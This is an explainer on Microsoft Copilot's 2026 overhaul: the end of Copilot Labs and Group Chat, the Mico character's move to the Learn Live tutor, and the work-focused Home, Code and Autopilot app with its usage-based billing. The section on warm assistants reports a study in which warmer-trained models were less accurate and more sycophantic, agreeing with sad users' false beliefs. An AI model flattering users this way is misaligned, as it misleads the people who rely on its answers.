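In the overview, Microsoft advised users to download media that other participants had shared, and implied that their own messages were safe. It contradicted this in the FAQ, where it told users to copy any important messages into a document as well. Someone who followed only the overview could have lost their own messages.

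### What people made in Copilot Labs

Neowin's *Copilot labs* reported that Microsoft opened Copilot Labs to a small group of users in October 2024. The first experiment was Think Deeper, which used OpenAI's newest models to reason about difficult questions. Microsoft later opened Labs to all Copilot users, although it could still limit access to particular experiments.

Some experiments became ordinary features. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Labs and Copilot Vision* (2024) gave Think Deeper and Vision as examples and said both had become free for all Copilot users in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

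Other experiments remained in Labs. One turned a flat picture into a usable 3D object. Another, Audio Expressions, made audio from a written prompt using Microsoft's own speech model, MAI-Voice-1, as *Microsoft’s Two New AI Models Rival OpenAI's Similar Options* (Crouse, 2025) reported that August. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025) announced that Audio Expressions' Story Mode would illustrate each story with a new image.

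Microsoft also used Labs to test whether people wanted to see a face while they talked to Copilot. An experiment called Appearance gave the assistant facial expressions that changed during the conversation. Copilot Portraits offered 40 animated faces that looked more human. Thurrott described Portraits as a response to users who had asked for something to look at during voice chats.

Microsoft warned that 3D models, audio clips and other content from Labs would not move to the merged app, so users had to download anything they wanted to keep before Microsoft updated their accounts. This advice was in the FAQ on both 13 and 28 August.

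### Frontier and the MAI Playground

Microsoft named two places where people could try early features after Labs closed. They have different entry requirements, and neither covers everything Labs did.

| | Copilot Labs | Frontier for individuals | MAI Playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any Copilot user, with limits on some experiments | Microsoft 365 Personal, Family and Premium subscribers | Anyone with a Microsoft account |
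| Price | Free | No charge beyond the subscription | Free |
| What people can try | Experiments such as 3D objects, audio and animated faces | Early features in the Office web programs and the desktop Copilot app | Microsoft's own speech, image and transcription models |

Frontier was at first only for businesses that paid for Copilot. In *Microsoft Frontier Program expands to individual Microsoft subscribers*, Hurst (2025) announced that individuals with a paid plan could join from autumn 2025. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Frontier*, they have to turn it on separately in the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In the desktop Copilot app, Microsoft shows the features to subscribers automatically and marks them "(Frontier)". People with a free account cannot use Frontier.

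The MAI (Microsoft AI) Playground is a website for testing AI models that Microsoft has developed itself. Office Watch's *Microsoft’s MAI Playground* lists three models there. One reads text aloud in 15 languages and can whisper or sound sad on request, another makes pictures, and a third turns recordings into text. The image model gave Office Watch an error message for all but very short prompts. By August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*, people could also try newer image and speech models there.

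The Playground may not be open in every country. FastestVPN's *How to Get MAI Playground Access* reported in April that only people in the United States could use it. That may no longer be true, since Office Watch tested a newer image model and described the site as open to anyone. Labs had been available worldwide, with some differences between countries.

People who used Labs to narrate stories can do much the same in the Playground for free. The Labs tool for making 3D objects has no obvious replacement, because Office Watch did not find one in the Playground and Microsoft does not list one among Frontier's features for individuals. Microsoft warned that features might "differ from previous Copilot Labs experiences".

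### Why 18 August is the wrong end date

Microsoft began updating accounts on 18 August. It said in its FAQ that the updates would "roll out gradually" and that the timing for Labs might vary by account. Fortune (2026) reported that features would start to disappear from that date, which was more accurate than The Next Web's report that Group Chat, Copilot Labs, Podcasts and Deep Research would all retire that day.

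A user whom Microsoft moved in late October could have kept both features for about ten weeks after their supposed end. If that user read on 19 August that Labs had closed, they might have assumed their 3D models were already gone and missed the chance to download them. The FAQ gave users no way to find out when their accounts would be updated, so the safest course was to save everything immediately.

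Group Chat was more complicated because members of the same group could lose it at different times. If Microsoft updated one friend's account in August and another's in October, the first would lose access while the second could still open the conversation. Microsoft did not explain how the chat would work for those who remained.

In the 13 August version of its FAQ, Microsoft told guests only that they might see a notice that Group Chat was retiring if they followed an invitation link. By 28 August, it had added that guests would lose access after their own accounts were updated.

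TestingCatalog's *Microsoft tests Group conversations on Copilot* described an unreleased version of Group Chat that let guests join by typing only a name. If Microsoft kept that option after the launch, some guests had no account to update, and the FAQ did not explain when they would lose access.

### The reasons Microsoft gave

Microsoft said it was retiring Group Chat to "focus on streamlined, high-quality interactions" and would apply lessons from the feature elsewhere in Copilot. It did not say what those lessons were, how many people had used Group Chat, or why shared conversations were less streamlined or lower in quality than private ones.

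The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the launch ten months earlier, when Microsoft presented conversations with other people as an advantage over its competitors. The change of leadership from Suleyman to Andreou may partly explain the inconsistency.

Microsoft had not given up on group conversations with AI. Its August lists of retiring features did not include Teams Mode. In July it was still documenting Mico, an AI member for GroupMe chats, which *What is Mico on GroupMe?* distinguished from the animated Copilot character of the same name. Microsoft seems to have wanted to keep such conversations in its messaging apps, where groups already existed.

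OpenAI also wound down group chats in ChatGPT, and from 9 July people could no longer create or join them. In *Group chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI called the feature a pilot and said that ending it would keep the product simpler. The two companies dropped group chats within six weeks of each other, which suggests that the feature had not become important to either chatbot, although neither company gave usage figures. OpenAI was more generous than Microsoft with old conversations. Users could still read them, and outside the UK they could keep sending messages for the time being.

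Microsoft said it ended Labs because it wanted "a more unified approach" to early access, so that people could find experiments and give feedback more easily. This makes some sense for subscribers, who now use the same programme as business customers, but less for free users, who had one place to look for experiments and now have a website with a narrower range of tools.

The leaked July memo was blunter, listing Labs among the things that were not working. Office Watch's *Microsoft Kills Copilot Podcasts and Labs* claimed that hardly anyone had used Labs, though it gave no figures, and that Labs gave businesses no reason to pay for Copilot. The commercial argument is plausible for Frontier, which requires a paid plan. The MAI Playground is free, but it also helps Microsoft sell its models, because developers can try them there before paying to use them in their own products.

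## Mico's move from Copilot Voice to Learn Live

In August 2026, as part of the merger, Microsoft began removing Mico from ordinary voice conversations in Copilot. The animated blob had reacted to users' speech in the consumer app since October 2025. Voice conversations continue without it, and Mico remains as a tutor in Learn Live, a spoken study mode.

### The character Microsoft launched

Microsoft introduced Mico and Group Chat on 23 October 2025. Associated Press (2025) described Mico as a floating cartoon face, shaped like a blob or a flame, that changed colour and spun around. Andreou told the news agency that Mico's expression would change if someone talked about something sad.

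Mico seems to have come from Appearance, the Copilot Labs experiment with facial expressions. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft tests Mico, a new tutor for Copilot Study Mode* described an unreleased version and still called the feature Appearance.

Mico was the visible part of the assistant, while Copilot supplied the answers. A memory feature released the same day let Copilot recall facts about the user. Mico appeared mainly in voice conversations and study sessions, so people who typed their questions would rarely have seen it. Users could change its colours with a shuffle button or a spoken command such as "turn forest green", according to *Mico*, Zuo's post on the product-discovery site Product Hunt. Tapping Mico repeatedly turned it into Clippy, the paper clip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office.

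Microsoft called Mico an "optional visual presence", but Warren reported in *Meet Mico, Microsoft’s AI version of Clippy* that it was on by default in voice mode, though users could turn it off. Many people would therefore see Mico without choosing it, so the number who saw it would not show how many liked it.

At launch, Mico was available only in the United States. Warren's article originally listed the United Kingdom and Canada as well, based on a draft of Microsoft's announcement, and was later corrected.

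### Why Microsoft wanted a face

Suleyman's main argument was that personality could set Copilot apart. In July 2025, he said Copilot would have "a kind of permanent identity", live in its own room and age. A month later, as Axios' *Microsoft bets on friendlier AI companion called Mico* (2025) recalled, he wrote that companies should build AI for people and "not to be a digital person". The two statements are hard to reconcile, since an assistant that ages and has a home sounds much like a digital person. Mico, which had expressions and colours but no room, was a modest version of the July idea.

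Suleyman had taken a similar approach at Inflection, which he co-founded after DeepMind. The company promoted its chatbot, Pi, as emotionally intelligent. Axios reported that Pi declined after Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

The commercial logic was reasonable. The Next Web argued that if assistants answer about equally well, people will choose the one they most enjoy using. But it noted that this helps Microsoft only if people switch to Copilot, and that warmth is hard to measure.

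Andreou, then head of product and growth at Microsoft AI, told Warren that the technology would fade into the background and that people would "build this connection" with the "cute orb". In the Associated Press interview, Andreou placed Mico between developers who avoided giving their AI any kind of body and those who offered AI girlfriends, two approaches that Microsoft disliked. Andreou also said that Mico should not flatter people or prolong conversations to increase the time they spent with it. Andreou argued that flattery might please users at first but did not move them closer to their goals.

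Microsoft also had the practical aim of getting people to talk to their computers. Many find this awkward, and Windows Central reported that Microsoft hoped an expressive face would make it easier. At the time, the company was advertising Windows 11 machines on television as "the computer you can talk to". Warren noted that Microsoft had tried to popularise talking to PCs a decade earlier with Cortana, its previous voice assistant.

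Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Associated Press that how much personality an AI assistant should have depends on the user. Programmers who use advanced AI tools may prefer one that behaves like a machine, while people who are wary of machines may do better with one that seems more human. On this view, a character that is on by default for everyone will suit some users and irritate others.

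The change of leadership in March 2026 only partly explains Mico's removal, though commentators later cited it as the reason. GeekWire's *Farewell, Mico* (2026) described the character as Suleyman's bet on warmth and contrasted it with Andreou's emphasis on "real work", but Andreou had been one of Mico's most prominent advocates. Andreou's priorities, or the evidence available to Microsoft, must have changed within ten months.

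### What changed in August 2026

Microsoft told users that Mico would disappear from Copilot Voice when the company updated their accounts, but they could still talk to Copilot. Past voice conversations stay in the chat history and move with the account.

According to a Microsoft help page from 15 August, users start a voice conversation by pressing the microphone icon and talking after the greeting. Copilot replies aloud, and a written transcript is available afterwards. Microsoft sets no general limit on voice use, but it may end a long conversation automatically, and subscribers get priority when capacity is short. Someone who practises job interviews with Copilot can therefore continue to do so, but Mico no longer appears on screen and reacts to the answers.

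The colours and other looks that people chose for Mico do not carry over to Learn Live. Microsoft suggested taking a screenshot of a favourite look before the update.

As with Group Chat, the date depended on when Microsoft updated each account, so some users probably still had Mico in their voice conversations in late October.

Mico had been part of Learn Live from the start, although Microsoft described the character as "moving to Learn Live". Warren's launch report presented Learn Live as a mode in which Mico became a tutor. Microsoft removed Mico from Copilot Voice, the more general of its two roles, and kept it in Learn Live. Engadget's *Mico, Microsoft's weird lil' AI guy, has been demoted* was more accurate than the headlines about Mico's death.

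On 28 August, Microsoft still said on its help page that Mico would continue in Learn Live. The company said it had no further details to share about whether Mico would return to Copilot Voice. It is unclear whether Mico was still available as a tutor in December.

### How a Learn Live session works

A student starts a Learn Live session by saying what they want to learn. Microsoft calls the mode a "Socratic tutor" because Copilot leads the student towards an answer with questions instead of giving it immediately. Microsoft's *Copilot for college students* (2025) describes this as talking a subject through "one question at a time". Copilot also uses visual cues and an interactive whiteboard. Microsoft suggests using Learn Live for tasks such as preparing for final exams and practising a language.

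Suppose a student asks why winter is colder than summer. In an ordinary voice conversation, Copilot might explain the tilt of the Earth's axis in a few sentences. In Learn Live, it might first ask whether the student thinks the Earth is farther from the Sun in winter. If the student says yes, Copilot can point out that Australia has summer in January, then ask what else could cause the difference. The student does more of the thinking, so the lesson takes longer.

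In TestingCatalog's description of the tutor before the launch, Mico was yellow instead of its usual blue, wore a hat and glasses, and appeared in the lower left corner beside a board that showed a question about what the student would like to learn. The board did not work yet. When the tester asked to see something on it, Mico acknowledged the request but nothing appeared.

Learn Live was also limited to the United States at launch, and its later requirements are not entirely clear. In the January 2026 version of its page for college students, Microsoft said that students needed a school email address and an education account to turn on Study Mode. Microsoft listed Learn Live separately but also called it a "voice-based study mode". If the same rule applied to Learn Live, most adults who had talked to Mico at home would have lost access to the character. In August, however, when asked whether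 people could still use Mico, Microsoft answered "Yes, just in a different place" and mentioned no such requirement.

Microsoft has a similar study tool that schools could easily confuse with Learn Live. Microsoft's *Study and Learn Agent overview* describes an agent that teaches mainly through written chat, with flashcards, quizzes and matching exercises. The agent can work from a student's own documents and comes with education licences at no extra cost.

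### Whether tutoring suits Mico better

Microsoft said it kept Mico in Learn Live because tutoring sessions "give Mico more to react to and teach through". This is plausible, since a tutor's face could show a student that an answer is nearly right or direct attention to part of a diagram. In a general conversation, the face could do little more than mirror the user's mood. Students also expect a tutor to respond to them, whereas someone who wants a recipe read aloud may not care about Copilot's facial expression.

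Some news outlets were unconvinced by Microsoft's explanation. Engadget compared it to telling children that the family dog has gone to live on a farm. The Next Web described it as the kind of thing a company writes when a product has failed and nobody wants to admit it.

These criticisms don't rule out Microsoft's explanation, because a character that adds little to everyday conversation could still be useful in lessons. But Microsoft offered no evidence that students learn more, or study for longer, when Mico is on the screen. Showing this would require comparing the same lessons with and without the character, since any benefit could come from the questions and the whiteboard alone.

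### The comparison with Bob, Clippy and Cortana

Journalists compared Mico with Microsoft's earlier characters when it was introduced and again when it left Copilot Voice. GeekWire traced those characters back to 1995, and VentureBeat (2025) and Axios gave reasons why some of them failed.

| Character | Introduced | What it did | How it ended | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | March 1995 | Replaced the Windows program manager with a cartoon house and a guide dog called Rover | Discontinued after about a year | Poor performance and usability, and widespread mockery |
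| Clippy | Office 97 | Offered help with documents without being asked | Off by default in Office XP, removed in Office 2007 | Interrupted people with unwanted advice |
| Cortana | 2014 on phones, 2015 on Windows 10 | Answered spoken requests | Standalone app retired in 2023 | Microsoft turned to business software and Copilot |
| Mico | October 2025 | Reacted visibly during voice conversations | Removed from Copilot Voice from August 2026, kept in Learn Live | Microsoft says it has more room to grow as a tutor |

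Some articles date Clippy's end to 2001 and others to 2007. Microsoft switched it off by default in Office XP (2001), but people could still turn it on until Office 2007.

Mico is most often compared to Clippy, and Microsoft encouraged the comparison. "Clippy walked so that we could run," Andreou joked to Warren. Unlike Clippy, which interrupted people who were trying to write a letter, Mico appeared only after someone had started a voice conversation. Reimer said that Clippy "was not well-attuned to user needs at the time", and thought people were much more ready for such a character in 2025.

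The other Mico, the text-based AI member for GroupMe chats, is more like Clippy. In a help page from July 2026, Microsoft said it "doesn't wait for commands". People could not mute it, but they could remove it from the group or ask it to talk less.

Microsoft Bob is a weaker comparison for Mico. Bob replaced the normal way of using a computer with a cartoon house, so anyone who disliked the house had a harder time doing ordinary tasks. People could use every Copilot function without Mico.

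Cortana's history resembles Mico's more closely. VentureBeat noted that Cortana was well received at first but lost importance as Microsoft concentrated on business productivity. Microsoft moved Mico out of Copilot Voice during a similar shift towards work. The main difference is that Cortana was the assistant itself, so retiring it removed functions, while Copilot Voice kept all of its functions without Mico.

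The Next Web argued that Mico was the first of Microsoft's characters to go because it was unremarkable rather than embarrassing. Cortana is a clear counterexample, since Microsoft replaced it with a newer product rather than removing it over a scandal. The article also cited no evidence of what users thought of Mico, so it is uncertain how unremarkable the character was.

Microsoft kept Clippy in Office as an option for several years after turning it off by default, and it could have done the same with Mico in Copilot Voice. People who found Mico annoying could already switch it off, so annoyance alone does not explain why Microsoft also removed it for those who liked it. More likely, Microsoft no longer wanted to develop a character for general conversation while it was cutting other consumer features.

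### What is known about warm and animated assistants

Microsoft does not appear to have published any test results for Mico. It said the character had helped it learn about "warmth, expressiveness, and how people want to talk with AI", but did not say what it had learned. Outsiders do not know how many people switched Mico off, or whether those who kept it talked to Copilot more often.

The consumer app's overall audience is a poor substitute for such figures. Apptopia estimated that use of the app on US phones fell steeply in the months before the merger, while Mico was part of it. This suggests that Mico was not enough to keep people using Copilot, but the fall might have been larger or smaller without it. Many of those users may also have typed all their questions and never seen Mico.

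Research on other chatbots gives some idea of what a warmer voice can do. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more engaging voice. At first, voice users seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. Heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness and dependence in every version.

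The random assignment makes the comparison between voices fairly strong. The finding about heavy use is weaker because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. The experiment did not include an animated face, so it cannot show whether Mico would have made people more attached to Copilot.

Warmth can also make answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) compared five language models with versions trained to respond more warmly. The warmer versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad.

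That result concerns the words a model produces. Adding an expressive face to an accurate model need not change its answers, and a model without a face can still be warm and unreliable. At launch, Microsoft offered a conversation style independent of Mico called "real talk", which challenged the user's assumptions. Removing the face therefore does not mean Microsoft has given up on personality. The company said that what it had learned about warmth was still shaping Copilot.

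Mico's short run also does not show that people dislike assistants with a personality. OpenAI had far more users than Microsoft, and in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore some of the personality that ChatGPT had lost in an August update. He said people who wanted ChatGPT to act like a friend should be able to have that.

Emotional attachment remains a concern for Learn Live because its users are likely to include young people. When Mico launched, the Associated Press reported that children were increasingly using chatbots for emotional support as well as homework. The month before, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into possible harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots, though Microsoft was not among the companies under investigation. Students have fewer occasions to confide in a tutor that keeps to the lesson than in an open-ended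 companion, but Microsoft has kept Mico, its most expressive character, in the part of Copilot designed for students.

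## What the merged app became: Home, Code and Autopilot

On 25 September 2026, just over five weeks after it began moving accounts, Microsoft announced a redesigned version of the merged app. It has three main parts. Home combines chat, Office editing and Cowork, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks. Code builds small applications from a written description, and Autopilot is an agent that keeps working while its user is away. Most customers could not use the new version that day.

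The merged app was the "super app" that Nadella had promised investors in July. Microsoft officially called it simply Copilot (Quickenden, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot*). Executives had shown it to corporate customers two days before the announcement.

### Home

Home is the screen where people start. *Microsoft Launches Its All‑In‑One Copilot App* (Anderson, 2026) showed it with a single prompt box in the middle and two buttons below, Chat and Cowork. A menu on the left listed Home, Code and Autopilot, followed by search, a library and plugins. The sample prompt asked Copilot to catch the user up on a client's account and turn the open items into a plan.

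Suppose an employee of a consulting firm has to prepare a quarterly report for a client. The employee has a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and is signed in with a work account. They might start in Chat by asking what the firm has agreed with the client since the last report. Copilot then searches the emails, meetings and files the employee already has access to.

Work IQ is the system that picks out the relevant material. Microsoft had used the name in May for a switch in the app's settings. Spataro (2026), who is in charge of marketing Microsoft's AI for work, said in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Work IQ sets Copilot apart. Spataro argued that a model with access to all of a company's data still has to filter out what is irrelevant. This is difficult because customers add 10 billion files to Microsoft 365 every week. Copilot can also use figures from Power BI, Microsoft's tool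 for business charts, and in late September Microsoft was about to start testing access to sales and support records.

The employee then asks for the whole report. A feature called Auto chooses which AI model handles a request and how much effort to spend on it. For a larger job like this, it may suggest moving from Chat to Cowork. According to Microsoft's November post *Home*, if the employee agrees, Copilot carries over the prompt and the relevant parts of the chat so they don't have to explain the job again.

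Cowork carries out the steps and produces the report as a Word document, perhaps with a spreadsheet of the figures and some slides. The employee can edit these files inside the Copilot app at the same time as colleagues, and Copilot saves them in OneDrive. In a version that Microsoft began testing in November, Auto also splits a complicated job among several agents working in parallel and combines their results.

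If the firm reports to the client every quarter, the employee can set up a project, which keeps the chats, tasks and finished files together. They add the client's instructions and the main sources once, and Copilot checks those before it searches the rest of the company's data. The name "project" could confuse people who came from the consumer app, because Microsoft had moved their old projects to Notebooks. Microsoft is now developing Notebooks into a shared space for teams called Workspaces.

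Home will also have a view called Today, which lists the messages, meetings and tasks that need attention and prepares drafts for the user to approve. The employee might find there a draft reply to the client's latest question without having asked for one.

### Code

The client may want to follow the project's progress between reports. With Code, the employee can describe a dashboard in ordinary language, such as one comparing hours worked with the budget, and Copilot writes the program. Spataro wrote that making such tools was becoming "as basic a skill as writing a memo". Code uses the same underlying technology as GitHub Copilot, but Microsoft designed it for people who don't write software.

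According to Constantin's *‘A new OS for work’* (2026), the program runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what it can affect. The firm can then host it inside its own tenant using Copilot Managed Runtime, a service that also handles sign-in through Entra ID and keeps earlier versions of the program. These functions matter because an employee who cannot read code would struggle to notice a security mistake in it.

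Quickenden saw supervising programs made by employees as new business for the consultants who help companies with Copilot. That seems right, because a company where hundreds of people make their own dashboards will eventually have many that nobody maintains, and some will show wrong figures. Managed Runtime makes these programs easier to find and control, but somebody still has to check that the hours and the budget are correct.

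### Autopilot

After finishing the report, the employee could have Autopilot prepare for the next one. They give the agent a name, a role and a goal, such as collecting material for the client's next quarterly report. Autopilot can then follow the project's Teams channel, record decisions and remind colleagues when their figures are due. Colleagues can mention it in Teams or Outlook as they would a person. The material should be ready when the employee returns from two weeks' leave.

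Microsoft previously called the Autopilot agent Scout. Quickenden described Scout as AI that ran on the user's machine, while Autopilot runs in the cloud and so works even when the user's laptop is off. GeekWire traced the agent's origins to Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

Cowork and Autopilot differ mainly in when they stop. Cowork completes the job it is given and delivers the result, while Autopilot has a continuing goal and can resume work without a new prompt. Autopilot also has its own identity, memory and workspace, which should help administrators tell its actions from its owner's.

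A continuing agent also has more chances to do something its owner did not intend. If Cowork misreads the client's budget, the employee can catch the mistake when reading the report, whereas Autopilot may have asked three colleagues for the wrong figures before anyone checks its work. Andreou said at the launch that the autonomy and flexibility that make such agents useful also make them "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". Microsoft says that Autopilot stays within the organisation's permissions and that companies can audit what it does.

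### What customers could use, and when

Microsoft announced Home, Code and Autopilot together but released them separately. Private previews are open to fewer customers than Frontier. A "generally available" feature has left testing, but customers may still need a particular licence to use it.

Millward (2026) reported the planned dates in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, published in the trade magazine CRN on 29 September. Microsoft gave an update on 17 November at Ignite, its annual conference for business customers.

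| Feature | Plan in late September | Status on 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Home, with Chat and Cowork | Frontier in the coming weeks | Generally available |
| Office editing in the app | Part of Home | Generally available |
| Today | Private preview in October | Private preview |
| Code | Frontier by the end of September | General release due within weeks |
| Autopilot | Private preview by the end of September | Beginning to reach Frontier |

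Reports in September differed on when Code would be released. Millward reported that Microsoft expected broad availability "in the coming weeks". Herrera (2026) wrote in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* that Microsoft had set no date for the general release of most of the new features. At Ignite, nearly two months after its first such promise, Microsoft again promised Code within weeks. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) gave December as the expected month.

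By late November, Copilot could write the report for the consulting firm's employee if the firm had the right licence and paid for Cowork. The dashboard and the agent were available only to organisations in Frontier, and Autopilot was still being rolled out to them.

Office Watch tried to measure how much of what Microsoft announced across the whole conference had been released. It counted 215 separate features in the 59 items on Microsoft's official list, of which 76, or 35%, were generally available. Another 8 were available at extra cost, and 109 were previews or limited to Frontier. The remaining 22 were promised for later, most without a date.

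The 35% figure covers everything Microsoft announced at Ignite, not just Copilot. Two-thirds of the ready features were for Azure (Microsoft's cloud platform) and other developer tools. The remaining 25 were split among Microsoft 365 users, administrators and customers of Microsoft's Dynamics business software. Office Watch concluded that very little would change that week for most Microsoft 365 users, and that the two practical additions, Home and Office editing, had already been announced.

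### Whether Nadella's July deadline was met

On the July call with investors, Nadella had set the end of September as the deadline for the super app. Some press reports were vaguer. Three days after the call, Gizchina's *Microsoft Plans Copilot AI "Super App" With Chat, Coding, Cowork, and Autopilots* (2026) said to expect the app "later this year", and in mid-August Fortune wrote of "the coming months". Both descriptions are consistent with Nadella's deadline, but neither report mentioned it.

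Microsoft unveiled the app five days before the deadline, but on 29 September Home had yet to reach Frontier and Microsoft was planning only a private preview of Autopilot. If Nadella meant that Microsoft would present a single app by the end of the quarter, the company kept his promise, though not as investors may have understood it, which was that customers would be able to use the app by then. Seven weeks after the deadline, only chat and Cowork had reached general release together.

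Autopilot's delay is not surprising, since the agent acts without supervision. Herrera reported that a wider release would depend on how testers rated it, which is a sensible condition. The July promise was flawed because it put an everyday chat tool and an experimental agent on the same schedule.

### What is free and what costs extra

Microsoft sells access to the new Copilot through a subscription or licence, and charges extra for some functions based on how much people use them.

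The charges for Cowork are the best documented. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), published on 16 June, said that employees need the Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and that Microsoft bills their organisation in Copilot Credits for the tasks they run. Neowin's *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork now generally available with usage-based billing* (2026) gave the price as $0.01 per credit. The number of credits depends on which AI model Cowork uses, how much information it retrieves, which tools it calls and how long it runs.

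The number of credits varies with the job, but a client report that used 500, for example, would therefore cost $5. An employee who delegated six such reports a month would add $30 to the firm's bill, as much as the list price of the licence. A report based on two years of emails would probably cost more than one based on a single spreadsheet, and the employee may not know in advance how much more.

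Microsoft claimed, based on its own test, that a prompt in Copilot Cowork cost 30–40% less on average than one in Anthropic's Claude Cowork connected to Microsoft 365. A cheaper prompt saves money only if the result is about as good, because an employee who has to ask twice loses the saving.

Companies can limit these charges. Cowork was off by default when it was released in June, and Dawn's *Microsoft launches AI agent with pay-as-you-go pricing* reported that organisations could cap spending by employee, team or department. Microsoft later reversed the default for small and medium-sized firms with Copilot Business licences, turning on billing by use for eligible services from 2 November unless the firm changed the setting. Small firms without their own administrator are the customers most likely to miss such a change.

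Chris Regan, who runs a company in New Jersey that sells and manages Microsoft products, told Millward that most customers were staying within what their licences included. But a few unexpected enthusiasts, he said, reached their quota a week into the month and kept asking for more. This is one reseller's experience, but it suggests that firms may learn little from the average cost per employee, because a handful of people can account for much of the bill.

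According to Herrera, businesses and individuals pay by use for the most autonomous functions. This is more precise than Millward's report that Home, Code and Autopilot all followed usage-based billing, because ordinary chat in Home remains part of the licence and the app still has a free version.

| Function | Free personal account | Paid plan for individuals | Work account | Extra charge by use |
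|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Yes, within limits | Yes, with higher limits | Yes | No |
| Cowork | No | No confirmed terms | With the Microsoft 365 Copilot licence | Yes |
| Code | No | Premium and Pro, through Frontier, planned for late 2026 | Through Frontier | Yes |
| Autopilot | No | No date announced | Through Frontier | Yes |

Microsoft's plans are least clear for individuals. The company planned to offer Code to Premium and Pro subscribers, which leaves out people on the cheaper Personal and Family plans, even though they can join Frontier. Herrera's statement that individuals would pay according to use implies that Microsoft intends to sell them some of its agents, but it doesn't give a date or price. Office Watch complained that Microsoft rarely specifies which licence a new Copilot feature needs, and advised people to believe in a feature only when it appears in their own app.

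### Work first

Several journalists concluded that Microsoft had given up on the personal assistant. Kahan (2026) wrote in *מיקרוסופט מרימה ידיים* ("Microsoft gives up"), an article for the Israeli news site ynet, that the business product was absorbing the consumer version and that Microsoft was pushing personal features aside. The French developer site Developpez reported in *Microsoft se retire de la course aux chatbots personnels* that Microsoft had officially left the race for personal chatbots to focus only on businesses. Herrera wrote more mildly that the company had "returned to basics" by aiming its most capable technology at business customers.

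Nadella called Copilot "a new OS for work", and Microsoft introduced Home as a "starting place for work". Its examples were about client accounts, project deadlines and budgets. By contrast, Meta's Muse, a personal agent that had found an early audience among consumers, helped people with food orders and bank statements.

Microsoft kept a free version, still sold four plans to individuals and intended to give some of them Code, so "exclusively" is too strong. A freelance designer with a Premium subscription, for example, has clients and invoices, and could use a small program that tracks unpaid bills as easily as any employee could. Kahan's description is more accurate, because Microsoft did move consumers into a product it had built mainly for offices.

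Annie Pearl, the Microsoft vice-president responsible for the Copilot app, described the aim to Herrera as an "all-in-one productivity suite" where people could ask questions, delegate complicated work, build software and automate tasks. The best answer to the critics is that none of these activities is limited to an office. A parent could have the app compare ten summer camps, and a sports club could use a program to track its membership fees.

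But the answer applies only to people who have access to the functions. The parent with a free account still has chat but has lost podcasts, group conversations and free research reports. Microsoft had not yet offered that parent an agent that could do the comparison. The criticism is therefore right about free users. They gained better privacy terms in the merger, but nothing in the September announcement was mainly for them.

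The result is more mixed for Premium subscribers. They kept the research agent and may soon be able to build small programs, at a price that had not risen since 2025. But they are increasingly paying for a version of an office product, so people who subscribed because they liked talking to Copilot have less reason to stay than people who use it to do their accounts.

Microsoft's choice makes commercial sense because its business customers already keep their documents and email in Microsoft 365, an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. That advantage does not help with general questions, such as one about a recipe.

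### Reactions

The first reactions were mostly about strategy, because few people outside Microsoft could use the product. In *The AI built for work*, written for Windows Central, Rubino (2026) called the new Copilot a "strategic reset" that placed a single, simpler assistant at the centre of Microsoft's long-term plans. Quickenden thought it should be the biggest shift in Copilot since its launch, with Autopilot perhaps the most significant part. Both published on the day of the announcement, and Quickenden relied on Microsoft's descriptions and pictures, so neither account is evidence that the agents work well.

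Competition was a common theme in commentary on the app. OpenAI had released its own super app in July. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*, described Microsoft's app as a new attempt to get more people to use Copilot and highlighted the move towards usage-based billing. Herrera saw the launch partly as a defence of Office, since a company whose staff write reports with another firm's agent may eventually question whether it needs to pay for Word.

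Microsoft's use of other companies' models is part of that defence. Employees can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic if their organisation permits it, or leave the choice to Auto. Spataro argued that no lab is best at everything. Offering this choice reduces the risk that a customer leaves because a rival's model has improved, but it also means Microsoft sells its competitors' work and depends on them for part of the product.

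The pricing could be harder to defend than the design. When GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began charging by use in early June, some developers' bills rose sharply and they reacted angrily. Office workers are less used to thinking about what a request costs. Microsoft now shows users how many credits they have spent and how many remain, which will help careful users but may also discourage people from trying the functions Microsoft most wants them to adopt.

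Office Watch was the most sceptical, accusing Microsoft of blurring the difference between finished products and plans by using words like "introducing" for both. It pointed out that the company had "introduced" some of the same features several times. The complaint fits the new Copilot. Microsoft promised the app in June and July, unveiled it in September and presented much of it again in November, when two of its three main parts were still in testing.
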